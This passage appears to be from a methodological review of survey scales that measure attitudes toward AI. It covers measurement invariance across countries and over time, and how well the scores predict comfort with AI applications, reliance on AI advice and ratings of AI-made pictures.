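| Strict | the error variances as well | treating scores as equally precise |

If a stricter model fits nearly as well as the one before it, the scale passes that step. A common rule allows the CFI to fall by up to 0.010 and the RMSEA to rise by up to 0.015.

Two countries can score differently on an attitude scale even when their people have the same attitudes. Suppose that people in countries A and B have identical attitudes toward AI and rate their agreement with four favourable statements about it from 1 to 10. In B, many employers require their staff to use AI, so people there agree more strongly that they will use it in future, whether or not they like it.

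| Item | Average in A | Average in B |
|---|---|---|
| AI will improve my life | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| AI will improve my work | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| I will use AI in the future | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| AI is positive for humanity | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Scale score | 6.25 | 6.55 |

With 1,000 people in each country and a standard deviation of 2, the gap of 0.30 is more than three times its standard error. A researcher would wrongly report that people in B like AI more, and a larger sample would make that conclusion look more certain. A test of scalar invariance would detect the problem, because people in B agree with the third item more than their other answers predict.

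The test cannot detect a tendency in one country to choose higher numbers on every item, because this raises all the intercepts together, just as a more favourable attitude would. Including both favourable and unfavourable items offers some protection, but the AIAS-4 does not have this mix.

### The AIAS-4 in Poland, the UK and the USA

Talik and colleagues compared a second group of 511 Polish adults with the 230 British and 300 American respondents from Grassini's original study. All three groups showed the same single factor. The loadings matched across countries except for the item on whether AI is positive for humanity, which the researchers had to let vary. The model then clearly failed the test of scalar invariance, with the CFI falling by 0.025 and the RMSEA rising by 0.06.

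Average AIAS-4 scores therefore cannot show in which of these three countries people like AI most. It is safer to compare how strongly attitude predicts another variable in each country, because that comparison depends mainly on the loadings, and three of the four loadings matched.

Translation may explain part of the mismatch. The Polish version of the humanity item reads roughly "is positive for humanity/brings humanity benefits". The second phrase is missing from the English and is narrower than the first, since a person could see benefits from AI without thinking it good for humanity overall. The Polish respondents were also about eight years older on average than the British ones, and the British and American answers dated from 2023 or earlier. The analysis cannot separate the effects of language, age and time.

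### The GAAIS in translation

Teams in many countries have translated the GAAIS, and they disagree about how to handle items that work badly. The table below covers the Spanish team's study, an Italian one by Cicero and three colleagues (2025), and a Hungarian one by Rózsa, Bandi and colleagues, *General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)*.

| | Spanish | Italian | Hungarian |
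|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 644 | 236 | 704 |
| CFI and RMSEA, original model | 0.851, 0.082 | 0.865, 0.077 | 0.951, 0.058 |
| Changes | four items dropped, three pairs of errors allowed to correlate | two pairs of errors allowed to correlate | none |
| CFI and RMSEA after changes | 0.926, 0.069 | 0.907, 0.064 | – |
| Groups compared for invariance | men and women | none | men and women |

Two of the teams found that two factors describe the answers better than one, and the Hungarian team's exploratory analysis also pointed to two. The fit of the two-factor model is harder to compare because the teams used different statistical methods. When Rózsa and colleagues fitted the same model to the same Hungarian answers with another method, the CFI fell from 0.951 to 0.892 and the RMSEA rose from 0.058 to 0.099. The Spanish team used that second method, so its CFI of 0.851 should be compared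 with 0.892. The gap between Spain and Hungary is then much smaller than it appears in the table.

Arees and colleagues dropped the items about organisations using AI unethically, being impressed by AI, AI making many errors, and AI doing routine jobs better than employees. They argue that the remaining items cover similar content, but this is doubtful for the negative subscale. No other item is about errors, and only one of the six remaining negative items, the one about spying, concerns a specific misuse. The Spanish negative subscale therefore measures dread more purely than the original and captures less of whether people expect AI to work properly.

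The statistical case for dropping the errors item is that it was already the weakest negative item in Britain and its loading in Hungary was only 0.13, so the negative factor explained less than 2% of the variation in answers to it. Rózsa and colleagues kept it, along with two other weak items, so that their version would match the original. This is better for comparing countries, because researchers can exclude an item from the analysis later but can't add one that respondents were never asked. A researcher with data from Spain and Hungary could compare the 16 items that both versions contain.

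The Spanish team chose the changes after looking at data from 644 people, then checked the new model on two halves of the same sample. The model fitted both halves, but a new sample would have been a stricter test because these people's answers had already determined which items to drop.

Even studies in the same language may use different versions of the GAAIS. About six weeks after the study by Cicero's team appeared, *Validation of the general attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale in the Italian context* (Sacco, Manzi and colleagues, 2025) reported a separate Italian validation with samples of 205 and 121 adults. In China, Huang and colleagues shortened the scale to eight favourable and seven unfavourable items, the version used in *The relationship between medical students' attitudes toward artificial intelligence and their personality*, while Zeng and colleagues gave nurses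 all 20 items. In Japan, Yamaguchi, Hashimoto and Saito (2025) removed one item after surveying 3,689 people for *GAAIS-J*.

Most invariance tests of these scales compare groups within one country. The Spanish and Hungarian versions of the GAAIS passed tests comparing men and women. Li and colleagues tested the Chinese ATTARI-12 across genders and academic disciplines, and Rodriguez-Sanchez and Garcia-Moro tested the AIAS-4 across genders among 407 Spanish students. Such tests are useful for studying gender differences, but they don't show whether a Spanish average can be compared with a British one, because men and women in one country read the same words. None of the three teams in the table tested their translation against answers from another country, though Rózsa and colleagues plan a study with data from several.

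### A scoring puzzle

Comparing averages also requires knowing which way the items were scored. In the Hungarian study, scores on the negative items correlated at −0.38 with scores on the positive items and were higher among anxious people, so a high score on the negative items presumably means more concern, the opposite of the official scoring.

The averages for single items suggest that the Hungarian scores were reversed. Hungarian respondents averaged 3.40 on finding AI sinister and 2.70 on AI being used to spy on people, close to the British averages of 3.44 and 2.67 after reverse-scoring. If the Hungarian figures showed agreement, respondents would have been readier to call AI sinister than to agree that it is used for spying, which is hard to believe. The Italian averages were similar, at 3.31 and 2.67, and there too the negative subscale was negatively correlated with a favourable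 view of using AI.

The most likely explanation is that the Hungarian and Italian tables of averages show reverse-scored answers, while the correlations use the original direction. If so, the Hungarian average of 3.12 on the negative subscale nearly matches the British 3.10. If the table instead shows agreement with the negative statements, the Hungarian average is 2.88 on the British scoring, which means the Hungarians were somewhat more concerned than the British. Readers cannot tell which is correct without the raw data.

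### What a thorough test involves

The most extensive test across countries concerns confidence rather than attitude. In *Mapping AI learning readiness self-efficacy worldwide*, Oksanen, Osma and colleagues surveyed people about five statements, such as being confident in their ability to learn to use new AI technologies. The dataset has 20,173 observations, with 13,796 from the 12-country comparison and the rest from extra surveys in Finland. Professional translators prepared the version in each language, and other translators translated it back into English to check the meaning. Because the team ran all 12 surveys in October and November 2024, timing cannot explain differences between the countries, whereas it might for the AIAS-4.

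| Step | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | 0.989 | 0.109 |
| Metric | 0.988 | 0.087 |
| Scalar | 0.979 | 0.097 |
| Strict | 0.958 | 0.116 |

The scale narrowly passed the scalar step, where the CFI fell by 0.009 against a limit of 0.010, and failed the strict step. The RMSEA of the first model was above 0.10, the relaxed limit the team had adopted because the test involved so many groups.

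Average scores ranged from 19.3 in Japan to 28.7 in Brazil, on a scale from 5 to 35. The gap is about 1.4 standard deviations, too large for small differences in item baselines to explain. But the Brazilian sample overrepresented educated people with good access to digital technology. All five statements express confidence, so if people in one country tended to choose high numbers, their average would rise without causing the invariance test to fail. Comparing national averages requires representative samples as well as invariance.

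Oksanen and colleagues also measured attitude, using four favourable GAAIS items. Attitude was the strongest predictor of confidence in all 12 countries, with standardised coefficients from 0.38 in Japan to 0.61 in Germany. They tested the confidence statements for invariance but not the attitude items, so differences between the coefficients may partly reflect how the attitude items work in each language. It is safer to conclude that attitude predicted confidence in every country than that it did so most strongly in Germany.

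The five confidence statements are also close variants of one another. Translation and local circumstances can affect answers in many more ways when an attitude scale covers jobs, privacy, daily life and the future of humanity, so the same test would probably be harder for such a scale to pass.

### Starting from a wider pool

Most AI attitude scales began with a few dozen statements at most, which limited what the final versions could cover. The Artificial Intelligence Attitudes Inventory, which Krägeloh and colleagues published in June 2025, began with 96, some of them written with the help of ChatGPT. The researchers kept eight of the 42 favourable statements and eight of the 54 unfavourable ones.

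Krägeloh and colleagues also used judgement to remove two statements that something bad might happen if people depend on AI too much, because "too much" makes them hard to disagree with. They removed another, about AI creating new forms of interaction, because it expresses a fact more than an opinion.

They removed one more item because people of different ages answered it differently even when their overall attitudes were the same. Psychologists call this differential item functioning, and checking for it tests invariance one item at a time. The final items showed no such problem across gender, age, education or region of the United States.

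This check supports the finding that better-educated Americans are more positive about AI. The study also found that White respondents had stronger negative views than Black respondents (averages of 26.8 and 23.4 on a range from 8 to 40), but the researchers did not test the items across ethnic groups. The study therefore offers less evidence for this gap, though it may well be real.

The wider pool brought in new subjects. Only one of the eight favourable items came from the older robot questionnaires, compared with four of the eight unfavourable ones. Fears about robots evidently carry over to AI better than hopes do. Even so, none of the final 16 items mentions job losses, one of the most common worries about AI. The method keeps items that fit a single dimension, so it can drop subjects even from a broad pool. The researchers tested the Inventory only in the United States, so whether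 it works elsewhere is unknown.

### Scores from different years

People now associate different things with the words "artificial intelligence" than they did when the first of these scales appeared. Respondents to the 2019 and 2021 surveys might have thought of Siri, self-driving cars or robots from films. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it had 100 million users within two months. Respondents today can draw on their own experience of using AI to write a letter or check a diagnosis.

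Some researchers have responded by naming the technology more precisely. *Developing and Validating the Chinese Version of the Attitudes Toward Large Language Models Scale* presents two five-item scales for users of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. One measures attitudes toward these models in general, and the other measures attitudes toward the respondent's main model. Both keep the ATAI's format. Naming a narrower object makes it clearer what people are evaluating and, by the principle of compatibility, should help predict how they respond to chatbots. But scores from the new scales cannot continue a series that began with questions about AI in general.

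Keeping the old questions does not guarantee comparable scores either, because people with the same attitude can answer an item differently in different years, just as they do in different countries. As more employers adopt AI, for instance, the AIAS-4 average could rise only because more people agree with the item on future use.

Other items leave little room for scores to rise. Agreement with the statement about being impressed by what AI can do averaged 4.01 out of 5 in Hungary and 4.25 in Italy. If AI became far more impressive, people who already strongly agree could not give a higher answer.

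To measure real change in attitudes, researchers must give the same items to comparable people at different times and test whether the items still measure attitudes in the same way. They have rarely done this. British GAAIS averages barely changed between 2019 and 2021, but both dates precede ChatGPT. Stein and colleagues retested German students after only a month, which is too soon to show a trend.

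In the Finnish part of their study, Oksanen and colleagues also tested the confidence scale over time. They surveyed 2,109 working people in August and September 2024 and collected 1,680 responses between February and April 2025. The scale passed all four steps of the invariance test, with a CFI of 0.994 at every step. Average confidence hardly changed, from 23.1 to 22.8.

A stable average can hide changes in individuals. Between the two dates, people whose attitude toward AI became more favourable also tended to become more confident about learning to use it. Education, personality and a lasting habit of agreeing with statements cannot easily explain this link, because they stay much the same over half a year. The data do not show which change came first. People may grow to like AI as they master it, or a better opinion of AI may make learning it seem less daunting.

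### What opinion polls add

A poll estimates how many people in a population hold a view, so it needs a representative sample and usually reports each question separately. An attitude scale adds up several answers to score each person on a dimension, and its developers often recruit whoever is easiest to reach.

Spain has both kinds of data from 2024. In that year's national survey on science and technology, which Arees and colleagues summarise, more than 80% of people used AI. Almost half (49.8%) named greater efficiency as an advantage, while 42.4% were concerned about the security of personal data, 28.9% about more control by governments and 16.7% about more control by companies. These figures show which worries are widespread, whereas an average GAAIS score cannot. But they depend on the questions and answer options, so a poll with questions about jobs or false news could find different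 main worries.

The Spanish GAAIS sample from the same year is a poor guide to national opinion. Respondents found the survey through social networks and passed it on to people they knew, and 65% had a university education. Their answers are more useful for studying how views are related, such as whether people who see more benefits in AI also have fewer concerns.

Polls and scales suit different questions. A worry that nearly everyone shares is an important poll result, but an item about it may be dropped from a scale, as the job security item was from the GAAIS.

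Random error also matters less in a poll that reports an average than in a study that uses each person's answer to predict that person's response to an AI product. When a few thousand people answer one question, misreadings and passing moods largely cancel out in the average, though they can still make any one person's answer unreliable. A single poll question can therefore track a country's average attitude well from year to year and still be a weak predictor of whether a particular person will take a chatbot's advice.

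## Predicting comfort with AI applications and use of AI advice

Researchers have mostly tested AI attitude scales against ratings of imagined products, and much less often against observed behaviour. Scores predict the ratings fairly well, but the few studies of behaviour found weaker and less consistent relations.

### Matching the attitude to the response

Ajzen and Fishbein's principle of compatibility requires comparing how specific an attitude and an act are. To do this, they describe the act by four elements: action, target, context and time. For example, someone might ask a particular chatbot about a rash, at home, tonight. A general attitude toward AI matches only the target, and only loosely, because the chatbot is one of many AI systems. An attitude toward asking this chatbot about health matches both the target and the action, so it should predict the act better.

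A formula shows how much better a general score should predict an average over many products than the response to any one. Suppose the score correlates at r with the response to each product, and responses to different products correlate with one another at ρ. Then, for the average response to k products,

correlation with the average = r × √[k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)]

If an attitude score correlates at 0.30 with responses to each product, and responses to any two products also correlate at 0.30, the score accounts for 9% of the variation in responses to one product, 20% for an average over five products and 24% for an average over ten. The share rises because averaging reduces the effect of causes specific to one product. Schepman and Rodway give examples of such causes from earlier research on technology: extraverts tend to like TikTok, which gives them an audience, and introverts may prefer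 self-service checkouts, which let them avoid conversation.

Gnambs and colleagues accept that one general score suits only some purposes, and their nine-item scale for work, health care and education is a compromise.

### Comfort with 42 uses of AI

The 2020 study that introduced the GAAIS also tested it against specific uses of AI. Schepman and Rodway searched the websites of three British newspapers and chose 42 stories, each about something AI could do. The 99 working adults who answered the attitude items then read a one-line summary of each use. They rated how comfortable they would feel with AI doing it, from 1 to 5, and went through the list again to rate how capable AI was compared with humans.

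Comfort differed greatly between uses. Of the 99 people, 89 were comfortable with AI translating speech in real time, but only 12 with AI acting as a family doctor and seven with a virtual assistant listening in on homes to predict relationship breakdowns.

Schepman and Rodway used factor analysis to group the uses. One group had 13 uses involving big data and automation, such as checking legal documents or working in car factories. Another had ten that required human judgement, such as selecting staff, driving a car or writing fairy tales. Average comfort was 4.05 for the first group and 2.77 for the second. A separate analysis of the capability ratings gave two similar groups. The table shows how the average ratings correlated with GAAIS scores. A high score on the negative subscale means fewer concerns.

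| | Positive GAAIS | Negative GAAIS |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort: big data and automation | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Comfort: human judgement | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| Capability: big data | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Capability: human judgement | 0.52 | 0.18 |

The positive subscale accounts for 42% to 46% of the variation in comfort, which is a strong result for an attitude scale. The negative subscale accounts for 21% of the variation for big data and 13% for human judgement, although with 99 people this difference may be due to chance. Schepman and Rodway suggest that comfort is closer to a general attitude because it is more emotional than a judgement of capability. A person can also be enthusiastic about AI while recognising that current systems do some jobs badly.

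These correlations are for averages over 10 or 13 uses, so the correlation with any one use must be lower. The alphas of the two comfort scores imply that comfort with one use correlated at about 0.4 with comfort with another in the same group. By the formula above, the positive subscale would correlate at about 0.45 with comfort with a single use. It would therefore account for 20% of the variation in that comfort, compared with 42% to 46% for the averages. The negative subscale would account for about 10% of the variation for a single big-data use and 6% for a single human-judgement use.

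A person's response therefore depends heavily on what the AI is doing. Average comfort with an AI family doctor was 1.77. Given the correlation of 0.45 between enthusiasm for AI and comfort, someone two standard deviations above average in enthusiasm would be expected to rate the AI doctor at about 2.8, which is still slightly uncomfortable.

The two comfort scores also leave out 19 of the 42 uses. Schepman and Rodway dropped 13 because comfort with them was almost unrelated to comfort with several other uses, and six because they belonged to neither group. This was reasonable for finding groups, but it probably makes the GAAIS look like a better predictor than it is. If general attitude strongly influenced comfort with a use, that comfort should correlate with comfort with other uses, so the GAAIS probably predicts comfort with the dropped uses least well. These include psychological counselling,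 composing music, painting, and generating and summarising text, all of which people now use AI for.

Across the 42 uses, average comfort correlated at 0.83 with average perceived capability, so people were generally more comfortable with AI doing things they thought it did well. The largest exceptions were the assistant that predicts breakups and a system that uses facial recognition to fine jaywalkers. People were much less comfortable with both than the capability ratings would suggest, probably because both are intrusive. A person who likes AI in general can still object to particular uses like these.

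### The 2026 test with seven types of application

Schepman and Rodway used multivariate multiple regression to predict comfort with seven types of AI application from scores on the ten-item GAAIS. This method predicts all the outcomes together and estimates a separate coefficient for each subscale on each outcome. More favourable scores predicted greater comfort.

The result extends the 2020 finding to a shorter scale, but a statistically significant relation can be small. In a sample of 500, the size of the 2024 sample, a correlation of 0.09 is significant but accounts for less than 1% of the variation. An overall test of seven outcomes can also be significant when attitude predicts comfort well for some types of application and hardly at all for others. A company developing a medical product would therefore need the coefficients for medical applications.

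### Why comfort ratings flatter the scale

The attitude scores and comfort ratings come from questionnaires that the same people filled in at one sitting. This creates shared-method bias, in which two scores correlate partly because researchers collected them in the same way. If a habit of choosing high numbers accounts for 10% of the variation in each score, it adds 0.10 to the correlation between them, whatever the scores are meant to measure.

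The 2020 data allow a rough check on the effect of this habit. Choosing high numbers raises the comfort ratings and the positive GAAIS score but lowers the negative score, because its items are reverse-scored. The habit should therefore strengthen correlations with the positive subscale and weaken those with the negative one, which matches the pattern in the table. If it caused the whole difference between the subscales and affected both equally, removing it would leave correlations with comfort of about 0.56 for big data and 0.52 for human judgement, so most of the relation with the positive subscale would remain. But the difference could also be real, since someone can worry about AI taking control of people and still welcome AI that detects fraud.

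Other shared influences would raise the correlations for both subscales, so this check cannot detect them. A person in a good mood may give favourable answers throughout, and someone who has just called AI exciting may want to seem consistent later in the session, which took just under 19 minutes on average. Two of the rated uses, AI as a bank branch employee and as a call centre worker, also overlap in content with the GAAIS item about preferring AI for routine transactions.

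Finally, respondents were rating products they had to imagine. A one-line summary doesn't state the price or error rate or let people try the product, so they probably relied on their general view of AI. Schepman and Rodway suggest that people may have rated their comfort on the assumption that each system could fully do its job. Someone who has used the product knows more about it and has less need to rely on a general attitude.

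### Judging faces with AI guidance

In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Joe Pearson and colleagues showed 80 faces to 295 people recruited online. Half the faces were photographs of real people and half were computer-generated, and participants had to say which were which. Each face came with a card predicting the answer. The cards attributed the predictions to AI for some participants, chosen at random, and to humans for the rest. The researchers had invented all the predictions and made half of them wrong. Participants filled in the GAAIS after the task.

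In an earlier study, people without guidance judged the same kind of faces correctly about 67% of the time. The table compares what participants did with what someone with that accuracy would do if they ignored the cards.

| | Agreed with correct cards (of 40) | Agreed with wrong cards (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if people ignored the cards | 26.8 | 13.2 |
| Observed, AI guidance | 30.5 | 17.9 |
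| Observed, human guidance | 30.2 | 16.7 |

The guidance changed roughly one answer in ten, and its supposed source made no significant difference. The guidance raised agreement with wrong predictions at least as much as with correct ones. Pearson and colleagues conclude that people used it strategically, because they agreed with correct predictions much more often than with wrong ones. But people who ignored the guidance would show about the same gap, since they can often see the right answer for themselves.

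To test whether attitude affected performance, the researchers used two measures from signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell things apart from a leaning toward one response. If H is the share of correct cards that a person agreed with, F is the share of wrong cards they agreed with, and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

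c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

A higher d′ means better discrimination. By Pearson and colleagues' definitions of H and F, a negative c means a tendency to agree with the card, although they interpret it as a tendency to answer "real". Half of the correct cards and half of the wrong ones accompanied real faces, so a preference for "real" would largely cancel out. The overall averages support interpreting a negative c as a tendency to agree, since an H of 0.76 and an F of 0.43 give a d′ of 0.87 and a c of −0.26, close to the reported 0.90 and −0.28.

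On this reading, c is the study's measure of reliance, and GAAIS scores did not predict it. People who liked AI were not detectably more inclined to follow the guidance.

People with fewer concerns about AI were less accurate. In the whole sample, each additional point on the negative subscale, where higher scores mean fewer concerns, went with a d′ that was 0.15 lower. The difference was 0.19 among people with AI guidance, equivalent to about three more mistakes in 80 faces. The positive subscale had no effect. The relation in the whole sample is probably not due to chance, because its p-value of 0.004 remains significant after correcting for testing three scales against two outcomes.

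Pearson and colleagues conclude that people with more positive attitudes make less effective decisions when they receive AI guidance. The study found that attitudes were related to d′ but not to c, which suggests that something other than blind trust in the guidance was involved. Blind trust should affect c more than d′. For example, if someone who would be right 67% of the time alone follows the card blindly on 15% of faces, their c falls by about 0.20 and their d′ by only 0.12.

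Participants completed the GAAIS after judging the faces, so another possible explanation is that accuracy influenced attitude. Participants who were good at judging faces could see that many of the AI's predictions were wrong, which may have made them more worried about AI. The relation was significant in the AI group but not in the human group, which fits this explanation. However, the researchers analysed the groups separately, and a significant result in only one of them does not show that the groups differ.

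The experiment recorded 80 decisions per person, but they all involved one kind of task and one supposed adviser. Averaging them removes much of the random error, though the result still reflects only that task and adviser. A fairer test of the GAAIS would measure how the same people used advice from many AI systems.

### Trust in a particular adviser

Some studies have related advice-taking to trust in the system that gives the advice, which is a narrower attitude than the one the GAAIS measures. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, 410 people answered general-knowledge questions and then saw advice that was attributed to a language model but drawn from earlier participants' answers. When the advice conflicted with their first answer, people switched 58% of the time. Advice-taking correlated at 0.58 with trust in the model on that task and at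 0.41 with trust in the model in general.

The question about the task thus accounted for 34% of the variation and the broader one for 17%, as the principle of compatibility predicts. A question about AI as a whole would be even broader. But participants answered both questions after the task, so people who had taken a lot of advice may have reported more trust to match what they had done.

Even trust in a specific AI system can be a weak predictor of how experts use its advice. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that, in an experiment with more than 220 dermatologists, trust in the system explained 5.8% of the variation in how far they moved toward its advice. Those who trusted it more were more likely to follow it when it was right, but less likely to keep their own correct judgement when it was wrong. The article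 reports that trust explained 24.1% and 21% of the variation in these two tendencies. The test statistics imply about 6% and 4%, so the published percentages appear to be correlations (0.24 and 0.21) that should have been squared.

Attitudes may affect whether people ask for advice more than whether they follow it. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports an event-planning experiment in which people who thought generative AI more capable requested its advice more often, but their reliance on the advice they received was largely unrelated to their attitudes. The researchers suggest that reliance depends more on how good each piece of advice looks, which is plausible because people can judge advice directly once they have seen it. However, the reported statistics imply a sample of roughly 180, and a study of that size would fail to detect a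 true correlation of 0.15 about half the time. Participants also rated their attitudes at the end, when the task might already have changed them.

People's confidence in their own knowledge is also related to how much AI advice they accept. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had people make a series of personal finance decisions with AI help. The advice was always appropriate, yet people who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted less of it as the session went on. The decline was smaller when the AI gave no advice on some decisions. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the decline to the effort of repeatedly comparing the AI's advice with one's own judgement. A single measurement of general attitudes cannot predict such a change within a session.

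### Intending to use AI and using it

Many studies that claim to predict AI use measure only whether people say they will use it. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of questionnaires about generative AI, recommends measuring trust, reliance and dependency separately. It describes a three-item trust scale that predicted people's intention to rely on AI. But it notes that a trust score alone cannot show whether someone relies on AI with good judgement, which depends on whether their trust changes with evidence about the system's performance.

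People's intentions can be a poor guide to whether they use AI, even for very simple tasks. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 498 American adults four short tasks each, such as adding two numbers or finding a spelling mistake, with a chatbot available on the page. Participants used the chatbot on 47% of tasks. A separate sample, who only said how they would prefer to do the tasks, chose AI for 33%. For the easier versions of the tasks, actual use was 38% and stated preference was 20%.

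The study measured intentions and behaviour in different people, so it cannot show whether those who intended to use AI most also used it most. An intention measure could rank people correctly and still underestimate how much they all use AI. The setting may also explain part of the gap. The chatbot was directly below the answer box, and Yu and colleagues counted a single prompt as use, even though some participants were only curious or checking an answer.

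In another experiment, Yu and colleagues randomly assigned people to do two tasks either with AI or alone, then let them choose whether to use AI for the next two. Those who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. Because assignment was random, differences in general attitude cannot easily explain this gap. Two people with the same attitude score may therefore use AI at quite different rates because of what they did a few minutes earlier.

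People also describe their past use inaccurately. In the face study, participants who said they had always used the guidance agreed with only 49.7 of the 80 cards on average, while those who said they had not used it agreed with 43.5. Self-reported use tells us something about behaviour, but its correlation with attitude may mostly reflect how people see themselves.

### Liking the adviser and following the advice

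In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a real lottery for £97 and had them decide how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Before deciding, participants discussed the choice with a chatbot, discussed it with another participant, or got no advice. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

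Participants rated the chatbot as more rational and more trustworthy than the human advisers, by almost one standard deviation on each. Yet average donations did not differ significantly, at £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. Among those who received advice, the amount they had in mind beforehand strongly predicted how much they gave.

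A favourable view of an adviser may still affect behaviour. When advisers suggested an amount to donate, the chatbot's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the humans' averaged £35.90, so someone who trusted the chatbot more and followed it more closely would have ended up donating a similar amount. How far each person moved toward the suggested amount would measure reliance better than the donation itself.

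Maier and colleagues gave participants 11 GAAIS items before the conversations, so the advice could not have influenced the answers. Their main analyses compare sources of advice rather than participants' attitudes, but the data are public, so other researchers could test whether people with more favourable scores moved further toward a chatbot's suggestion than toward a human's. Chatbots suggested an amount in 64% of conversations and humans in 33%. The test could use only these roughly 140 conversations, enough to detect only a large difference.

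## Pictures: technology attitudes and the rating of images thought to be AI-made

Researchers usually measure responses to pictures with ratings, because a picture gives no advice that people could take or ignore. Many studies have found that people give lower ratings to pictures they believe an AI made. Grassini and Koivisto (2024), in *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias*, concluded that people with a positive attitude toward technology show less of this bias. But participants guessed which pictures came from AI, the attitude questionnaire was about technology in general, and the published coefficients fit the conclusion only if low scores mean a positive attitude. Two smaller experiments are easier to interpret because researchers assigned the AI labels and measured attitudes toward AI itself.

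### Forty pictures without labels

Grassini and Koivisto recruited 206 British adults through Prolific and excluded five who failed attention checks. The other 201 viewed 40 pictures in random order. The image generator Midjourney (version 4) had produced 20 of them, and human artists had made the other 20. Both sets covered Cubism, Expressionism, Impressionism, traditional Japanese art and abstract art. The researchers did not tell participants where the pictures came from. Participants rated each picture on sliders from 0 to 100 for how much they liked it, whether it evoked positive emotions, whether a human (0) or an AI (100) had made it, and whether they had seen it before. They then filled in questionnaires on their personality, creativity, interest in art and attitudes toward technology.

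On average, participants liked the AI images more than the human ones (59.2 against 47.3), and the AI images evoked more positive emotion (52.2 against 42.3). But Grassini and Koivisto repeated each prompt until the result was acceptable, whereas they picked the human works from an image search without considering aesthetic quality and cropped them to Midjourney's square format. The ratings therefore don't establish that Midjourney makes better pictures than people, and the researchers themselves warn against treating the two sets as a fair contest.

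Participants could not tell the AI images from the human-made ones. When they rated how likely each image was to be AI-made, the average was 41.7 for the AI images and 43.3 for the human ones. Yet the more strongly participants believed that an AI had made a picture, the less they liked it.

### How AI images can score higher while AI guesses go with lower scores

These two results can both be true because they compare different things. In an invented example with two pictures, 60% of viewers guess that a human made each one and 40% guess AI.

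| | Liking among those who guess "human" | Liking among those who guess "AI" | Average liking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made picture | 65 | 55 | 61 |
| Human-made picture | 53 | 43 | 49 |

Viewers who guess that AI made either picture rate it ten points lower than viewers who don't. The AI-made picture is still rated 12 points higher on average than the other, because viewers are no more likely to attribute it to AI. If they could recognise AI images, their guesses would lower the average rating for those images and narrow the gap.

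In the real study, the average guesses for the two sets differed by 1.6 points out of 100, far too little to affect the comparison. The negative relation between guesses and liking comes from differences between people's guesses about the same picture and between each person's guesses about different pictures. The researchers estimated it with a regression that accounts for some people giving higher ratings than others and some pictures being better liked than others.

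### Whether the guess or the dislike comes first

Grassini and Koivisto call this relation a negative bias toward AI art, which is accurate if people rate a picture lower because they think an AI made it. But people may also dislike a picture first and then conclude that an AI made it. The study even asked participants how much they liked each picture before asking about its source.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) set out four explanations in *Beauty Is Human*, which can all be true at once. Believing that a person made a picture may make it more enjoyable. People may treat their enjoyment as evidence of a human maker because they assume a machine could not have moved them. Some other impression, such as a sense that every detail is deliberate, may affect both the rating and the guess. Finally, people may want their two answers to be consistent.

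Chen and colleagues examined how common the link is, using an online test that the blog Astral Codex Ten ran in late 2024. More than 11,000 people judged whether a human or an AI had made each of 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-made, and most then named a favourite. Of the 9,152 people who had also judged the source of their favourite, 76.6% thought a human had made it. Other people judged the same pictures human-made only 54.6% of the time. After adjusting for how readily each person answered "human" and how human each picture looked to everyone, they estimated the difference at 22.1 percentage points. It was almost the same for AI-made favourites (21.8) as for human-made ones (22.4), so people were not just recognising good human art.

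Respondents named their favourite after judging all the sources, so they could have chosen from the pictures they already believed were made by humans. Chen and colleagues therefore also reanalysed a poetry experiment in which 230 people rated each poem before guessing who wrote it. Each extra point on the seven-point rating scale went with a rise of 11.5 percentage points in the chance of guessing "human". As with the pictures, people rated the AI poems higher overall than the human ones (5.30 against 4.18). In an earlier experiment, Chamberlain and colleagues randomly assigned people to rate a set of images either before or after guessing their source, and found the same link between ratings and guesses in both orders. But the order of the questions cannot show whether ratings influence guesses or the reverse, because people may suspect AI before they give a rating.

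After the picture test, respondents rated AI art "on an artistic level" from 1 (most negative) to 5 (most positive). The favourite effect was 24.8 points among the most negative people and 16.6 points, about two thirds as large, among the most positive. If hostility to AI art caused the whole effect, it should nearly vanish among people who admire AI art. This suggests that much of the relation Grassini and Koivisto found could exist without any hostility to AI, but it is not conclusive, because people can admire AI art and still prefer human work.

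In the same data, respondents' opinions of AI art were only weakly related to whether they preferred AI-made pictures when there were no labels. Among the most negative respondents, 47% chose an AI-made favourite, compared with 60% of the most positive. Since 52% of the pictures were AI-made, the most negative respondents chose them nearly as often as they would have by picking at random. The groups differed more in who they thought had made their favourite. Among respondents whose favourite was AI-made, 80% of the most negative thought a human had made it, compared with 56% of the most positive.

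Part of this difference arose because critics who preferred AI pictures chose ones that looked human-made to everybody. When Chen and colleagues compared people with the same AI-made favourite, the difference fell from 24 points to nine. The remaining difference may arise because people who dislike AI art are more likely to think a human made a picture they love. But participants gave their opinions after the test, so judging the pictures could also have shaped those opinions.

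### What the technology questionnaire measured

Grassini had developed the AIAS-4, but this study instead used the attitude section of the Media and Technology Usage and Attitudes Scale. The section's 16 items cover positive attitudes, negative attitudes, anxiety and dependence, and a preference for switching between tasks. The positive items include "With technology anything is possible", and the negative ones include "New technology makes life more complicated". A person could agree with the first statement because of vaccines or solar panels and still object to AI-generated art.

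The principle of compatibility implies that a scale about AI should predict responses to AI pictures better than a scale about technology in general, and that a scale about AI art should predict them better still. General attitudes toward technology accounted for well under half of the variation in GAAIS scores in Schepman and Rodway's data, so Grassini and Koivisto's findings cannot show how well GAAIS or ATTARI-12 scores would have predicted the same ratings.

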